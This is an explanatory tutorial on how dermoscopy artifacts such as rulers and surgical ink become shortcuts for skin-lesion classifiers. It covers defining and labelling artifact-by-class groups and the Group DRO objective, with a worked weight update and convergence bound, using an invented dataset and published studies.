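# Retraining an image classifier with Group DRO after an artifact shortcut is found

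## How an artifact becomes a shortcut, and why average accuracy hides it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Most are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples. In dermatology, the pictures are often dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions, and the classes may simply be benign and malignant. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the diagnoses, without any information about which part of each picture matters.

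Dermoscopy images often contain artifacts, which are features that come from how someone took or processed the image and have no bearing on the correct class. Doctors lay a ruler beside a lesion to record its size or mark the skin with a surgical pen, and the lens may darken the corners of the frame. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a public dermoscopy collection, 3,445 have ruler marks, 621 have surgical ink and 9,187 have darkened borders.

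An artifact helps a classifier tell classes apart only if it appears more often in some classes than in others. A doctor who suspects melanoma has more reason to measure the lesion and mark it for biopsy, so a ruler or pen mark comes to predict the diagnosis. A shortcut is a feature like this, which predicts the class in the training data but may not do so in use. The doctor's suspicion is real evidence, but the doctor already has it, so a classifier that only repeats it adds nothing. The clue is also missing when nobody has yet measured or marked the lesion.

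### An invented dataset

The calculations in this and later sections use one invented dataset of 10,000 dermoscopic images, in which rulers appear mostly with malignant lesions. The table shows the dataset's make-up and the accuracy of two imaginary classifiers. The "ruler rule" classifies a lesion as malignant if the image contains a ruler and benign otherwise. The "lesion rule" uses only the lesion itself and is right 85% of the time in every row.

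| Group | Images | Share | Ruler rule | Lesion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without a ruler | 7,200 | 72% | 100% | 85% |
| Benign with a ruler | 800 | 8% | 0% | 85% |
| Malignant without a ruler | 200 | 2% | 0% | 85% |
| Malignant with a ruler | 1,800 | 18% | 100% | 85% |
| **Average accuracy** | | | **90%** | **85%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | | **0%** | **85%** |

A group is the set of all images that share a class and an artifact status, so two classes and one artifact that is either present or absent make four groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) forms groups the same way, pairing each class with each value of the misleading attribute. A minority group is one where the usual link between artifact and class doesn't hold, so it has few images. Here the minority groups are benign lesions with a ruler and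 malignant lesions without one.

The correlation between ruler and malignancy is 0.73 in the invented data, much stronger than in real collections. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) reports correlations of only 0.14 and 0.16 in the two parts of a random split of ISIC 2019. The exaggeration keeps the arithmetic simple, but a real model will usually fail less completely than the ruler rule.

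### How ordinary training picks up the ruler

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training images:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{\ell(x_1, y_1; \theta) + \ell(x_2, y_2; \theta) + \dots + \ell(x_n, y_n; \theta)}{n}$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct class, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from the correct class. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class.

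A model that has learned only that a fifth of the lesions are malignant does best by outputting a 20% chance of malignancy for every image, which gives an average loss of 0.50. Suppose it then learns to detect rulers and nothing else. Of the 2,600 images with a ruler, 1,800 are malignant, so it should output 69% for those. Of the 7,400 without one, 200 are malignant, so it should output just under 3%. This halves the average loss to 0.25, although the model still uses no property of the lesion.

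Under this policy, each malignant lesion without a ruler has a loss of 3.6, compared with 0.03 for each benign lesion without a ruler. But there are only 200 of these malignant lesions, so together they add just 0.07 to the average loss.

The model also learns from the lesion's appearance, because this can lower the loss further, but the ruler still influences its predictions. Ignoring appearance, the odds of malignancy are 1,800 to 800 with a ruler in the image and 200 to 7,200 without one, which differ by a factor of 81. Suppose that, within each class, lesions with and without rulers look alike. The model with the lowest possible average loss then gives a lesion 81 times higher odds of malignancy when a ruler is present than when it is absent. It will call a lesion without a ruler malignant only if the lesion's appearance is more than 36 times as common among malignant lesions as among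 benign ones, and an early or atypical melanoma may well fall short of that. This is the best use of the ruler for images that come from the same source in the same proportions.

Artifacts are also easy for a network to detect. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled seven kinds of artifact by hand in two dermoscopy datasets and trained a separate network to detect each kind. The detectors performed well even on images with 90% of the pixels covered.

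The same paper gives a more direct sign that diagnostic networks use what surrounds the lesion. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant image above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks reached 0.86 with whole images and still reached 0.71 when a black box covered the lesion and at least 70% of the picture. The AUC fell to 0.60 when the researchers also replaced the background with an average of the training images. Some of the information lost in that step may have been legitimate, since the skin around a lesion can matter to the diagnosis. No single artifact had more than a modest correlation with malignancy in these data. The researchers suggest that networks may combine several weak clues or exploit differences in equipment that people cannot see, and they think the second is more probable.

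### What the average leaves out

Average accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly. It is also a weighted sum of the accuracies in the groups, with each group's share of the images as its weight. For the invented data:

average accuracy = 0.72 × (benign, no ruler) + 0.08 × (benign, ruler) + 0.02 × (malignant, no ruler) + 0.18 × (malignant, ruler)

If a model went from missing every malignant lesion without a ruler to catching all of them, its average accuracy would rise by only two percentage points. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, would reveal the original failure because it would be zero.

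Splitting the results by class does little to reveal the shortcut. The ruler rule correctly classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 malignant lesions and 7,200 of the 8,000 benign ones, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Both are high because 90% of the malignant images contain a ruler and 90% of the benign images don't. Only splitting the results by both class and artifact shows that the rule's accuracy is 0% on malignant lesions without a ruler and on benign lesions with one.

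Testing on images the model has not seen does not solve the problem either. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, which has the same proportions as the whole. A test set of 2,000 images from the invented collection would hold about 40 malignant lesions without a ruler and 360 with one. The ruler rule beats the lesion rule by five points on this set, so a developer who compares average accuracy will pick the worse classifier. In a clinic that photographs lesions without rulers, the ruler rule calls every lesion benign. If a fifth of the lesions there are malignant, it misses every cancer but still scores 80%, while the lesion rule stays at 85%.

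Trained networks show the same gap in milder form. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with ERM on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. The network's average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. Average accuracy there was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

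Bissoto, Barata and colleagues exposed such reliance in dermoscopy by rearranging ISIC 2019 so that the correlations between several artifacts and the diagnosis reversed between the training and test images. For rulers, the correlation was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing. The ERM model's AUC on that test was 0.58, not far above chance.

### Documented cases

The clearest evidence on surgical ink comes from *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). Winkler, Fink and colleagues photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without violet pen marks, and ran the images through a network approved as a medical device in Europe. Ink lowered the network's specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising the number of false alarms from 17 moles to 58. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because ink raised the scores of moles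 and melanomas alike and left their order largely intact. The researchers suspect that ink was especially common among the melanomas in the training images, although their experiment did not examine those images.

The problem also occurs in newer kinds of model. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) added blue and purple dots to pictures of plain skin. The dots raised the probability of malignancy given by OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text. When the prompt included worked examples, the effect disappeared on lighter skin but persisted on darker skin.

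Rulers can impair a classifier even more than ink. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Four of the six bars cut the specificity of a market-approved network from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network classified every benign mole as malignant. The other two bars caused no such drop, so a test with only one style of ruler can miss a reliance on rulers that another style would reveal.

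That network's training data were proprietary, so the cause remained uncertain. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, therefore skewed a training set themselves by removing benign images with rulers and duplicating malignant images with rulers. Their model reached an AUC of 0.999 on plain images and 0.831 on the same lesions with rulers added, so a skewed training set is evidently enough to cause the failure.

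The best-known shortcut in chest X-rays is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It misleads a classifier in the same way as a by-product of imaging, although it is a treatment. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term "hidden stratification" for data whose classes contain unrecognised subsets on which a model may do much worse. A radiologist reviewing one network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then labelled which of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

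Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in that test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients doctors had already treated. The main reason to want such a classifier is to find untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill. The difference in AUC does not by itself prove that the network used the drain, since treated cases might be easier to recognise for other reasons. However, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models gave higher probabilities of collapsed lung when a drain was present, whether or not the lung had collapsed, which makes that alternative explanation less plausible.

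The pattern has also appeared in models with a different architecture. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on paired images and text, and five did better on X-rays with drains. The sixth had done no better than chance at recognising collapsed lungs in a separate test. The published drain labels covered only X-rays with a collapsed lung, so the researchers trained a separate network to label drains in the other two of the four groups, the X-rays without a collapsed lung.

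### The starting point for retraining

Retraining by group suits a team that has found an artifact its model relies on, perhaps through an error review like the radiologist's or a test with added rulers. The team also needs to still have the training images and be able to record whether the artifact is present in each one.

The team must first decide which groups to form and who or what will label the artifact. It can then retrain with group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group, or use a simpler method, such as giving small groups more weight, discarding images from large ones, or refitting only the network's last layer. Some groups may be nearly empty, and some labels may be wrong. The team also needs a rule for choosing among the retrained models and a test of whether the chosen one still responds to the artifact, and it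 must decide how much average accuracy to give up for better performance on the worst group.

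## Defining the groups and labelling the artifact

Retraining with Group DRO requires two labels for each image, one for its class and one for whether it contains the artifact. The class labels are already available from the original training. A person can record the artifact labels, or a program can infer them.

### Why the groups must cross artifact with class

It might seem enough to split the images into those with a ruler and those without, and then give the two sets equal weight. Suppose each image with a ruler in the invented dataset gets weight *a* and each image without one gets weight *b*. The odds of malignancy with a ruler, divided by the odds without one, are then:

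$$\frac{1800a / 800a}{200b / 7200b} = 81$$

If the team groups images only by whether they contain a ruler, the group weights cancel in the odds ratio between ruler and malignancy, so the ruler predicts malignancy as strongly as before. The weights also cancel if the team groups by class alone. With four groups, one for each combination of ruler and class, each group can have its own weight. Giving all four the same total weight brings the odds ratio down to 1, so the ruler no longer predicts the class.

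Grouping by artifact alone also hides the failure. The ruler rule is right on 69% of the images with a ruler and 97% of those without, so its worst-group accuracy appears to be 69%. It is 0% when the groups are also split by class.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested many groupings on four datasets. In one, the task was to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and a pacemaker predicted the diagnosis in the training images only. The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to calculate how close reweighting could bring the training data to data without the misleading correlation. The divergence started at 0.527 and did not change when they grouped by artifact alone or by class alone. Grouping by each combination of artifact and class reduced it to 0.113. When they trained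 models with Group DRO or balanced sampling, groupings that did not combine artifact and class tended to do worse than ERM.

The remaining divergence of 0.113 came from a second attribute, which in the X-rays was the patient's sex. The misleading correlation was stronger in one sex than in the other, and adding sex to the grouping brought the divergence to zero. Grouping by sex without the pacemaker did not help, although the ERM model was less accurate for one sex. Across the four datasets, grouping by the second attribute alone performed worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments. A gap in accuracy between two sets of patients is therefore a poor reason to group them separately unless the team knows what causes it.

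Crossing requires artifact labels in every class, which the published chest-drain labels did not provide.

### How the number of groups grows

With several artifacts, a group is one class combined with one value of each artifact. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) gives the count as the number of classes multiplied by the number of values each attribute can take. For two classes and *k* artifacts that are either present or absent, that makes:

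$$2 \times 2^k = 2^{k+1}$$

One artifact gives 4 groups, two give 8 and three give 16.

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues applied this scheme to ISIC 2019 with seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. Seven artifacts can occur in 128 combinations, which makes 256 possible groups with two classes. The researchers used only the groups that contained training images, just over 90 in total. Their training set had 12,360 images, an average of fewer than 140 per group, though common combinations have far more.

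Small groups shrink quickly when they are split by more artifacts. The invented dataset has 200 malignant lesions without a ruler. If 10% have ink, splitting them by ink leaves a group of 20 with ink, and splitting that group by an equally common artifact leaves about 2 with both.

### One artifact or all combinations

Working on one artifact at a time keeps the groups large and reduces the labelling work. Delzer and Bender (2026) did this when comparing correction methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, though they acknowledged that several misleading features can be active at once. However, the model can still use any artifact left out of the grouping.

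Defining a group for every combination of labels covers more artifacts and isolates their effects. In slides presenting the ISIC 2019 work, Bissoto and colleagues recommend that groups differ in only one or a few aspects, which groups defined by hospital rarely do. They also suspect that their fine-grained groups made Group DRO less sensitive to its settings, but did not test this separately.

The number of groups may matter less than their size. Alloula and colleagues randomly split each of their four groups into two equal halves, and performance barely changed. But real combinations of artifacts can leave only a handful of images in a group.

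A compromise is to cross only the artifacts that correlate noticeably with the class. In the training part of a random split of ISIC 2019, the correlation with malignancy was 0.14 for rulers, −0.14 for patches, 0.12 for dark corners and −0.10 for hair. It was 0.06 or less for gel bubbles, ink and gel borders. Keeping the four stronger artifacts would give 32 possible groups instead of 256. Networks may combine several weak clues, though, so a team should also keep any artifact that changes the model's output when someone adds it to an image.

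Another way to avoid tiny groups is to merge them with similar ones. For example, if only a few malignant lesions have a ruler, ink and gel bubbles, they can be added to the group of malignant lesions with a ruler and ink. This loses control over the bubbles but keeps it for the ruler and ink. Merging malignant lesions with and without rulers would defeat the purpose of the grouping.

For a single artifact, the team can also merge the four groups into two sets, one with the two groups that follow the usual link between artifact and diagnosis and the other with the two minority groups. In the invented data, these sets have 9,000 and 1,000 images. Counting each image in the smaller set nine times gives effective counts of 7,200 benign and 1,800 malignant images both with and without a ruler, which removes the correlation. Alloula and colleagues found that this two-set grouping matched the four-group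 one on divergence and came close to it in accuracy.

However, accuracy on the merged set is a poor measure of performance. Of its 1,000 images, 800 are benign, so a model that missed all 200 malignant lesions without a ruler could score 80%. The team should still report accuracy for all four groups.

### Artifacts that come in degrees

A ruler is either in the picture or not, but darkened corners range from a faint shadow to a thick black frame. To form groups, the team has to choose a threshold. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to every image in a set of celebrity portraits and varied its opacity from 0 to 1. They counted a watermark above 0.5 as present and a fainter one as absent. Images with opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 look almost identical but fall into different groups, while a barely visible watermark shares a group with one at 0.49.

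People may not agree on where the shadow begins in darkened corners. Wegley and colleagues held regular meetings to settle this, then corrected outlines that cut into the normal background or left out part of the shadow. Their labels are masks, which mark every pixel the artifact covers. A team can use a mask to calculate the darkened share of the picture and choose a cut-off later, or try several.

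Labelling the artifact at three levels, such as none, slight and heavy, would give six groups with two classes. This separates the clear cases from the doubtful ones and has little downside if all six groups stay reasonably large.

### Labelling by hand

The most direct method is for people to look at every image. Bissoto, Valle and Avila recorded seven artifacts in 2,594 images from ISIC 2018 and 872 from a teaching atlas, which took more than 24,000 yes-or-no judgements. Labelling a single artifact takes much less work. At five seconds per judgement, one person can check the 10,000 invented images for rulers in about 14 hours.

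Drawing masks takes far longer than labelling an artifact as present or absent. Wegley and colleagues' annotators laid a partly transparent black layer over each image with ink and traced the marks in green. Three reviewers then checked the ink labels, two checked the darkened borders, and senior investigators helped settle disagreements. Grouping requires only the presence or absence label, so masks are worth the effort mainly when the team has another use for them.

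A team can turn existing masks into artifact labels by labelling the artifact "present" in any image with a non-empty mask. This doesn't work directly for rulers in Wegley and colleagues' files, which combine hair and ruler marks in one type of mask, so a non-empty mask may show only hair.

People tend to miss faint or partly hidden artifacts and to disagree about borderline ones. For instance, Wegley and colleagues' annotators had to agree on how to tell surgical ink from debris. Writing a labelling rule with example images and having a second person label a sample will expose many of these disagreements early.

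### Training a classifier for each artifact

For a large collection, a team can label a subset by hand and train a network to label the rest. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues started with hand labels for about 2,600 ISIC 2018 images. For each of the seven artifacts, they took a network already trained on everyday photographs, trained it further to detect only that artifact, and used it to label ISIC 2019, which is roughly ten times the size of the hand-labelled set.

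The main danger is that an artifact detector will be less accurate on images from a new source. When Bissoto, Valle and Avila trained and tested detectors within ISIC 2018, the AUC was 0.98 for rulers and ink and 0.85 for gel bubbles, the hardest artifact to detect. On the teaching atlas, the AUC fell to 0.70 for rulers and 0.76 for ink, probably in part because the atlas has a different style of ruler. A team should therefore hand-label some images from every hospital or device in its collection.

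Even an accurate detector can put many wrong images in the minority groups. Suppose a ruler detector is wrong on 5% of the invented images, whether or not they contain a ruler. It correctly labels 190 of the 200 malignant images without a ruler, but misses the ruler in 90 of the 1,800 malignant images that have one. The "malignant without a ruler" group then has 280 images, of which 90 (32%) do have a ruler. Likewise, 360 of the 1,120 images in the "benign with a ruler" group have no ruler.

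The detector can also learn a shortcut. If 90% of the malignant lesions in its training set have a ruler, a malignant appearance becomes a clue that a ruler is present, and the errors will concentrate in the minority groups. Training the detector on equal numbers of images from all four groups removes that clue.

A person can then check the images that the detector puts in the two minority groups, which in this example means checking 1,400 images instead of 10,000. This removes all the false members but doesn't recover the 50 true members that the detector put in other groups. Wegley and colleagues labelled rulers in a similar way, with a program marking them and annotators correcting its output where necessary.

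### Clustering explanation heatmaps with SpRAy

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) needs no hand-labelled subset. It sorts images by which parts of them influenced the trained model, on the assumption that images where the model relied on the artifact will resemble one another. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. **Make a heatmap for each image.** Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's output and works back to the pixels. At each layer, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next layer, the relevance of neuron *i* is:

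$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

2. **Measure how similar the heatmaps are.** Each heatmap *h<sub>i</sub>* is linked to its nearest neighbours, with a strength that falls as the distance between them grows. The setting σ controls how fast it falls. All other pairs get a similarity of zero:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

3. **Reduce each heatmap to a few coordinates.** The similarities form a matrix *S*, and *D* is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The eigenvectors of *I* − *D*<sup>−1</sup>*S* with the smallest eigenvalues supply the coordinates, which place strongly linked heatmaps close together.

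4. **Find clusters.** A clustering program can do this, or a person can plot the points in two dimensions and draw the boundaries by eye.

5. **Interpret the clusters.** Someone looks at the images in each cluster, decides whether they share the artifact and gives the whole cluster one label.

Delzer and Bender illustrate this with images of handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The heatmaps formed two clusters, one where the model had relied on colour and one where it had relied on shape.

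SpRAy saves labelling but takes a lot of tuning. The results depended heavily on which network layer supplied the heatmaps, and the best layer differed between datasets. Four standard clustering programs almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand. Each minority group had only 10 images across training and validation. SpRAy was consistently accurate only on the simplest dataset.

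SpRAy's typical mistake is to find a different pattern from the one the team wants. When researchers looked for a colour difference in tissue images from two hospitals, SpRAy instead grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of some of them. In portraits, it picked out background colour instead of gender. Such discoveries can be useful in an audit, but they don't supply the missing labels. Heatmaps also reflect what influenced the model, so SpRAy may group an image whose ruler the model ignored with images that have no ruler.

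Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative except manual labelling. That seems too pessimistic when the artifact is known and visible, like a ruler, because a team can train a detector for it. SpRAy makes more sense when nobody has identified the artifact yet.

### Labelling with a vision-language model

In zero-shot labelling, a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, labels an artifact from a written description, without labelled examples of the task. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, labelled the backgrounds in Waterbirds with CLIP, which converts images and text into vectors that can be compared. They wrote one description of a bird in a forest and another of a bird on water, and gave each image the label of the description that matched it better.

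They compared this with two other methods that need no artifact labels. One clusters the images by their features. The other trains an ERM model and assigns the images that model gets wrong to the minority groups. The table shows how often each method's labels were right in its worst group. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.

| Labelling method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
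|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering image features | 17.9% | 62.4% | 13.3% |
| Using ERM errors | 16.1% | 16.5% | 40.3% |
| CLIP with text descriptions | 72.0% | 97.1% | 85.3% |

CLIP was clearly the best of the three, but it still mislabelled 28% of the images in its worst Waterbirds group. Faint ruler marks on skin are also an uncommon subject in captioned photographs, unlike backgrounds and gender.

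Models trained on dermatology images may be better suited to the task. *Derm1M* (2025) used two of them, DermLIP and MONET, to rank ISIC images by how well they matched terms such as "ruler", "hair" and "markers". The ten highest-ranked images for each term included some mistakes, and a top-ten list doesn't show how many rulers the model would miss in the rest of the collection. Research on zero-shot labelling continues, and *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses text descriptions to infer groups when labels are missing. For dermoscopy, the evidence so far supports using these models to find likely examples for a person to confirm, which is a low-effort way to build the training set for a detector.

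### Which images need labels

The amount of labelling depends on the retraining method, but every case below requires labels for the validation images, which the team uses to compare settings and choose a model.

| Method | Training images | Validation images | Separate held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All | Yes | Not needed |
| Reweighting or subsampling | All | Yes | Not needed |
| Last-layer retraining | Not needed if there is a held-out set | Yes | Small, with equal groups |
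| Up-weighting misclassified images | Not needed | Yes | Not needed |

The last row includes Just Train Twice, a method that trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first misclassified. Alloula and colleagues point out that it still needs some group labels to choose a model, although it is often described as needing none.

Last-layer retraining can greatly reduce the labelling work, because the team can use the class labels to search for the rare groups. Suppose the team wants a held-out set with 40 images from each of the four groups in the invented example. One malignant lesion in ten lacks a ruler and one benign lesion in ten has one, so checking about 400 images from each class should be enough. The team would then check about 800 images for rulers, compared with 6,000 for Group DRO if the training set has 6,000 images.

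The team needs artifact labels for the test images whichever method it uses, because it cannot calculate worst-group accuracy without them. These are the labels most worth making by hand. Delzer and Bender tested with the true labels even when they had trained on labels from SpRAy, so mistakes in the SpRAy labels could affect the models but not the measurement of their accuracy.

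## The Group DRO objective and its training algorithm

ERM looks for the best model for images that come in the same proportions as the training data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts instead from a set 𝒬 of distributions that the test images might follow, and looks for the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\left[\ell(x, y; \theta)\right]$$

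The result depends on what 𝒬 contains. It could hold every distribution within some distance of the training data, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that such a general set can include implausible distributions and make the model too pessimistic. Group DRO uses a narrower set, which contains every mixture of the groups. If *P<sub>g</sub>* is the distribution of images in group *g*, and there are *m* groups, the set is:

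$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \right\}$$

Let *L<sub>g</sub>*(θ) be the average loss in group *g*. The expected loss under a mixture is then a weighted average of the group losses, with the *q<sub>g</sub>* as weights. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on one group. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, which gives the Group DRO objective in two equivalent forms:

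$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

This is called a minimax problem. ERM minimizes the same weighted sum with the weights fixed at the groups' shares of the training data. Group DRO needs the group labels only to calculate the losses. The model never receives them as input, so nobody has to label artifacts once the model is in use.

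### What the objective protects against

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of the groups. In a clinic that photographs every lesion without a ruler, and where a fifth of the lesions are malignant, 80% of the images are benign without a ruler and 20% are malignant without a ruler. If the model's loss is at most 0.3 in every group, its average loss in that clinic is also at most 0.3, and the same holds for any other mixture of the groups.

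This limit on loss translates only loosely into accuracy. With two classes, a misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so an average loss of 0.3 allows an error rate as high as 43%. The actual rate will usually be much lower, but the team has to measure it. The limit also applies to losses on new images, whereas training can only lower the losses on the training images.

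The objective does not cover changes within a group. Suppose half of the malignant lesions without a ruler have surgical ink, and the model's average loss is 0.2 on those with ink and 1.0 on those without. The group's loss is 0.6. Changing the group weights changes how much this group counts, but half of its images still have ink. In a clinic that uses neither rulers nor pens, the loss on malignant lesions would be 1.0, and Group DRO cannot detect this unless someone has labelled the ink. A new style of ruler causes the same problem, because it changes the images in the two ruler groups without changing the groups' proportions.

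An inexact label can still help if it is closely related to the real artifact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their hair-colour experiment on the CelebA portraits without the label for gender, the misleading attribute. They used a lipstick label instead and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% for ERM.

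### The algorithm, line by line

Finding the worst group exactly would mean calculating every group's loss over the whole training set before each change to the model. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running weight for each group and updating the weights and the model in turn. The team chooses a step size η<sub>q</sub> for the weights and another, η<sub>θ</sub>, for the model's parameters. The weights can start out equal. Each iteration then has four steps:

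1. Choose one of the *m* groups at random, each with probability 1/*m*, and then choose a random image (*x*, *y*) from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of the image's loss, scaled by the step size:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\left(\eta_q \, \ell(x, y; \theta)\right)$$

3. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the image's loss, scaled by the new weight of its group:

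$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(x, y; \theta)$$

Step 1 chooses the groups with equal probability because step 4 already applies the weights. Averaged over many draws, the gradient step points in the direction that lowers the weighted sum of the group losses. If the images were drawn in their original proportions, each group's influence would be its weight times its share of the data. Malignant lesions without a ruler would then keep only 2% of their intended influence. If the weights were also equal, the algorithm would be equivalent to ERM.

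The exponential in step 2 makes the weights depend on losses from the whole of training. If every group gets an update at every iteration, a group's weight is proportional to exp(η<sub>q</sub> × the sum of its past losses). A group that stays a little worse than the others therefore gains weight steadily, while a single unusual batch has little effect if the step size is small. No weight reaches zero, so a group that the model has learned well can regain weight if its loss rises again.

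A simpler method is to train only on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm that did this unstable in some settings, and their convergence result relies on the gradual update. For the same number of passes through the data, Group DRO's run time differed from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

### One weight update on the ruler dataset

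In practice, training uses batches of images, and the program can update all the weights at once from each group's average loss in the batch. Critical Data's *GroupDRO (Worst-Group Robustness)*, the documentation for a program that detects shortcuts, gives this version of the update:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta_q L_g)}{\sum_{h} q_h \exp(\eta_q L_h)}$$

Suppose a model that relies on the ruler has a loss of 0.1 in each of the two large groups, 1.2 on benign lesions with a ruler, and 1.5 on malignant lesions without one. Each group's weight starts at 0.25, and the step size is 1.

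| Group | Loss | Old weight | Old weight × e<sup>loss</sup> | New weight | Weight in ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without a ruler | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Benign with a ruler | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Malignant without a ruler | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Malignant with a ruler | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **2.50** | **1** | **1** |

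The weighted loss with the new weights is:

$$0.11 \times 0.1 + 0.33 \times 1.2 + 0.45 \times 1.5 + 0.11 \times 0.1 \approx 1.09$$

The average that ERM minimizes is only about 0.22 for the same model:

$$0.72 \times 0.1 + 0.08 \times 1.2 + 0.02 \times 1.5 + 0.18 \times 0.1 \approx 0.22$$

Malignant lesions without a ruler contribute 14% of the average loss under ERM and 62% of the loss under Group DRO. Group DRO weights each of these 200 images 146 times as heavily as each of the 7,200 benign images without a ruler.

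The weights change again as the model improves. Suppose the next gradient steps bring the losses to 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, in the order of the table. Another update gives weights of about 0.08, 0.44, 0.40 and 0.08, so benign lesions with a ruler now have the most weight. Updating the weights during training is the main difference from ordinary reweighting, which fixes them in advance.

If the losses stayed at their original values, the weight would keep shifting to the worst group, malignant lesions without a ruler. After ten updates, that group would have 95% of the weight. The weighted loss would approach that group's loss of 1.5, as the objective requires.

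### What the convergence result guarantees

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss under certain conditions. The loss must be convex in the parameters, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The loss must also be non-negative and at most some value *B*<sub>ℓ</sub>, and the length of its gradient must be at most *B*<sub>∇</sub>. The parameters must stay in a convex region within a distance *B*<sub>Θ</sub> of zero.

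Let ε<sub>T</sub> be the gap between the worst-group loss of the model and the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed parameters could reach. The model here uses the average of the parameters over all *T* iterations. The expected gap then satisfies:

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le 2m \sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\right)}{T}}$$

The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so halving it takes four times as many iterations. The limit also grows slightly faster than the number of groups. Labelling a second artifact raises the number of groups from four to eight, which more than doubles the limit, and bringing it back down to its earlier value takes more than four times as many iterations.

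The result applies to a linear classifier trained with the logarithmic loss on fixed features, because that loss is convex. It does not apply to a whole neural network, where the loss is not convex and the algorithm may settle on parameters far from the best. The evidence that the algorithm works for networks comes from experiments. Mathematicians are still working on the non-convex case, and *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) uses Group DRO as one of its example problems.

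### Batches, step size and starting point

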